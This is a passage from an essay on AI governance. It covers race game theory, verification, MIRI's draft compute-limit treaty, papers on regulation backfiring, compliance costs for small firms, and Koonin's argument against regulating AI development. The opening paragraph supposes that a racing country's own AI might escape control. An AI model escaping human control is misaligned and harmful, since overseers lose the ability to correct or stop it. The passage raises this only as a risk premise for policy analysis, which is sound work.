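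The payoff of 4 is based on the assumption that the country that races alone can control what it builds. If the winner's own AI might escape control, racing alone could be worth only 2. Each country would then prefer to slow down as long as it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do so. Two governments with the same interests could therefore play different games because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Persuading a rival that the danger is real may help bring about a joint slowdown as much as any treaty clause would.

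Verification helps even in the original game. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, meaning before it has built a model so much stronger that the other country can't catch up. If they do, both countries race and get 1 each. Cheating is worth 4 − 3q on average, compared with 3 for honesty, so honesty is the better choice if inspectors catch more than one cheat in three. Verification also reduces the harm from trusting the wrong partner. If cheats are always caught in time, slowing down never leaves a country worse off than racing.

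In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, published a draft agreement built around verification. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, and monitored smaller ones down to 10²² operations. Members would also have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and house the chips where inspectors could monitor them.

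The two limits reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone training on an undeclared cluster of that size would make slow progress. Better training methods would weaken this protection, so the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient or verification harder. This ban is the draft's most troubling provision because it would be hard to enforce without watching people. Inspectors can count chips, but much of the forbidden research would resemble ordinary computer science. The researchers believe the agreement would work if countries adopted it now, but admit that the political will doesn't exist.

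AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with at most about a year for American action alone. But the overhang could be larger, so a collapse of the agreement could set off a very fast race. Without preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their chips at first because they could not prove how they were using them. The group therefore wants them to develop monitoring devices now and to limit the number of chips that a future agreement could not reach.

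### When rules make things worse

Two theoretical papers describe ways for a rule to backfire even without a foreign rival. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled two developers racing for a prize. A developer can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move s times as fast. If it skips them and wins, a disaster destroys its gains with probability p. When the prize is large, the outcome depends on where p falls:

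- below 1 − 1/s, skipping precautions is best for both developers together, and they do so;
- between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), both would gain if everyone took precautions, but competition leads them to skip them;
- above 1 − 1/(3s), developers take precautions without being forced.

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. A penalty for all risk-taking helps in the middle range but does harm below 33%, where it discourages useful speed. Regulators may not know which range applies. Han and colleagues therefore modelled a scheme in which developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and only those that break the promise are penalised. In their simulations, developers skipped precautions when the risk was low and mostly took them when it was high.

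The result depends heavily on who is harmed by a disaster. In the model, only the developer is. If each disaster also did outsiders damage worth ten times the prize, the lower boundary would fall from 33% to about 3%. The paper is therefore a good argument against penalising risks that companies bear themselves, but it doesn't show that rules against catastrophes would go too far. Its remedy also needs substantial penalties, and Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause carried none.

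In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) examined a rule that applies to only part of a supply chain. One company creates a general-purpose model and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety.

In the simplest example, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the law requires the second company alone to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49. The creator can do less because the second company must meet the standard whatever happens. If they split the revenue equally, the creator stops spending on safety altogether and its profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The second company has to do all the safety work, and its profit falls almost to zero.

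A stronger rule on both companies has the opposite effect. If the creator must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies could have agreed to this without a law, but each would have been tempted to spend less once the other had committed. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

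The good result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. They may do so for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they have little reason to pay for a lower chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The warning about weak downstream rules seems more robust, since it assumes only a powerful supplier that can leave safety work to its customers. Legislators who put all the friction on hospitals, app makers and other businesses that use AI could let the developers best placed to fix the model do less to make it safe.

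### Large companies and small ones

Fixed compliance costs are one reason to take the charge of regulatory capture seriously. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on them, while a startup with $10 million would spend half.

There is evidence for this from other industries. Abiri, who favours regulation, concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking reform after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In one survey, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Google gained share, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The number of suppliers recovered by the end of the year.

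Legislators have tried to avoid this with size thresholds. California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a developer at that revenue threshold, the $5 million in the example would be 1% of revenue, which is unlikely to drive it out of business. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar limits. The EU's extra duties for the most capable models start at 10²⁵ operations, and the law has no revenue exemption, though its fines are lighter for small companies.

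These exemptions weaken the charge that current frontier laws protect incumbents, but they increase leakage. DeepSeek's V3 model, the basis for R1, took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by a standard estimate, and its final training run cost about $6 million, though the company's total spending was much higher. A similar American model would fall below all of these compute thresholds. Lowering them to cover such a model would also burden more small developers. Legislators could instead set the threshold by measured ability, so that a small company is exempt until it builds something dangerous.

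Whether friction favours large companies also depends on its form. Paperwork and slow licences favour them because they can afford lawyers and can wait for approval, while a cap on compute works against them. A compulsory wait before a company may use its new model for research slows the leader more than a follower that is still using older models. If the leading laboratories lobbied only for paperwork, critics would have good reason for suspicion. But Amodei has also asked for a wait of 60 to 90 days. This would hold back Anthropic itself, though it would also prevent a rival from overtaking it quickly.

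### Koonin's case against regulating development

Koonin, a physicist and former senior official in the US Department of Energy, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI. He thinks they can't effectively restrain its development, for three reasons.

He first argues that a slowdown would be hard to verify. Making nuclear weapons takes large plants and rare materials, which inspectors can find. AI models are software that anyone can copy in seconds, researchers publish the methods, and the chips have many ordinary uses. He writes that an outside observer could not distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers from weather forecasting. His second argument is that countries follow their self-interest. They keep agreements while they sacrifice little and abandon them when they must sacrifice more, as he thinks they have done with climate treaties, and AI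 brings military power as well as wealth. Finally, he argues that AI has so many benefits that doctors, farmers and programmers would eventually turn against any government that held it back.

Koonin's argument about verification is strongest for small models and weakest for frontier ones. Meta reported that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 6.4 million chip-hours to train. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $13 million, so the provider would know it had an unusually large customer, even if a satellite could not tell what the computers were doing. Frontier models need far more chip-hours, their data centres use as much power as a city, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Koonin is right that inspectors can't control knowledge, and his argument will become stronger if better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

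He sets a demanding standard on self-interest. He acknowledges that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons slowed it but did not prevent it, which an advocate of friction would consider a success. The history he describes is a reason to expect cheating and to design agreements that survive some of it. Niall Ferguson, in a separate Hoover paper, draws on the history of nuclear arms control to recommend an early US–China détente built on limits to AI.

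People lose less from a slowdown if they can keep using existing models. A farmer who already has a good forecasting model loses only the improvements that a delay postpones. But those improvements are real benefits, and a long restriction would probably become unpopular if people could see a foreign rival enjoying them.

Koonin's plan includes more friction than his conclusion suggests. He wants frontier laboratories to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and accidents for a government body, and he sees merit in examiners who can require fixes before a problem becomes public. He would also seek narrow international agreements, for example on AI designed to make biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems. But he rejects slowing Western development without slowing others equally, which he calls "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

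He also wants the United States to stay at the frontier because it matters who is there. Being at the frontier gives American law more power than he acknowledges. As long as American companies build the most capable models, a rule that binds them governs when the next level of capability first appears anywhere. But a rule that slowed them too much would end their lead, and American law would lose this power.
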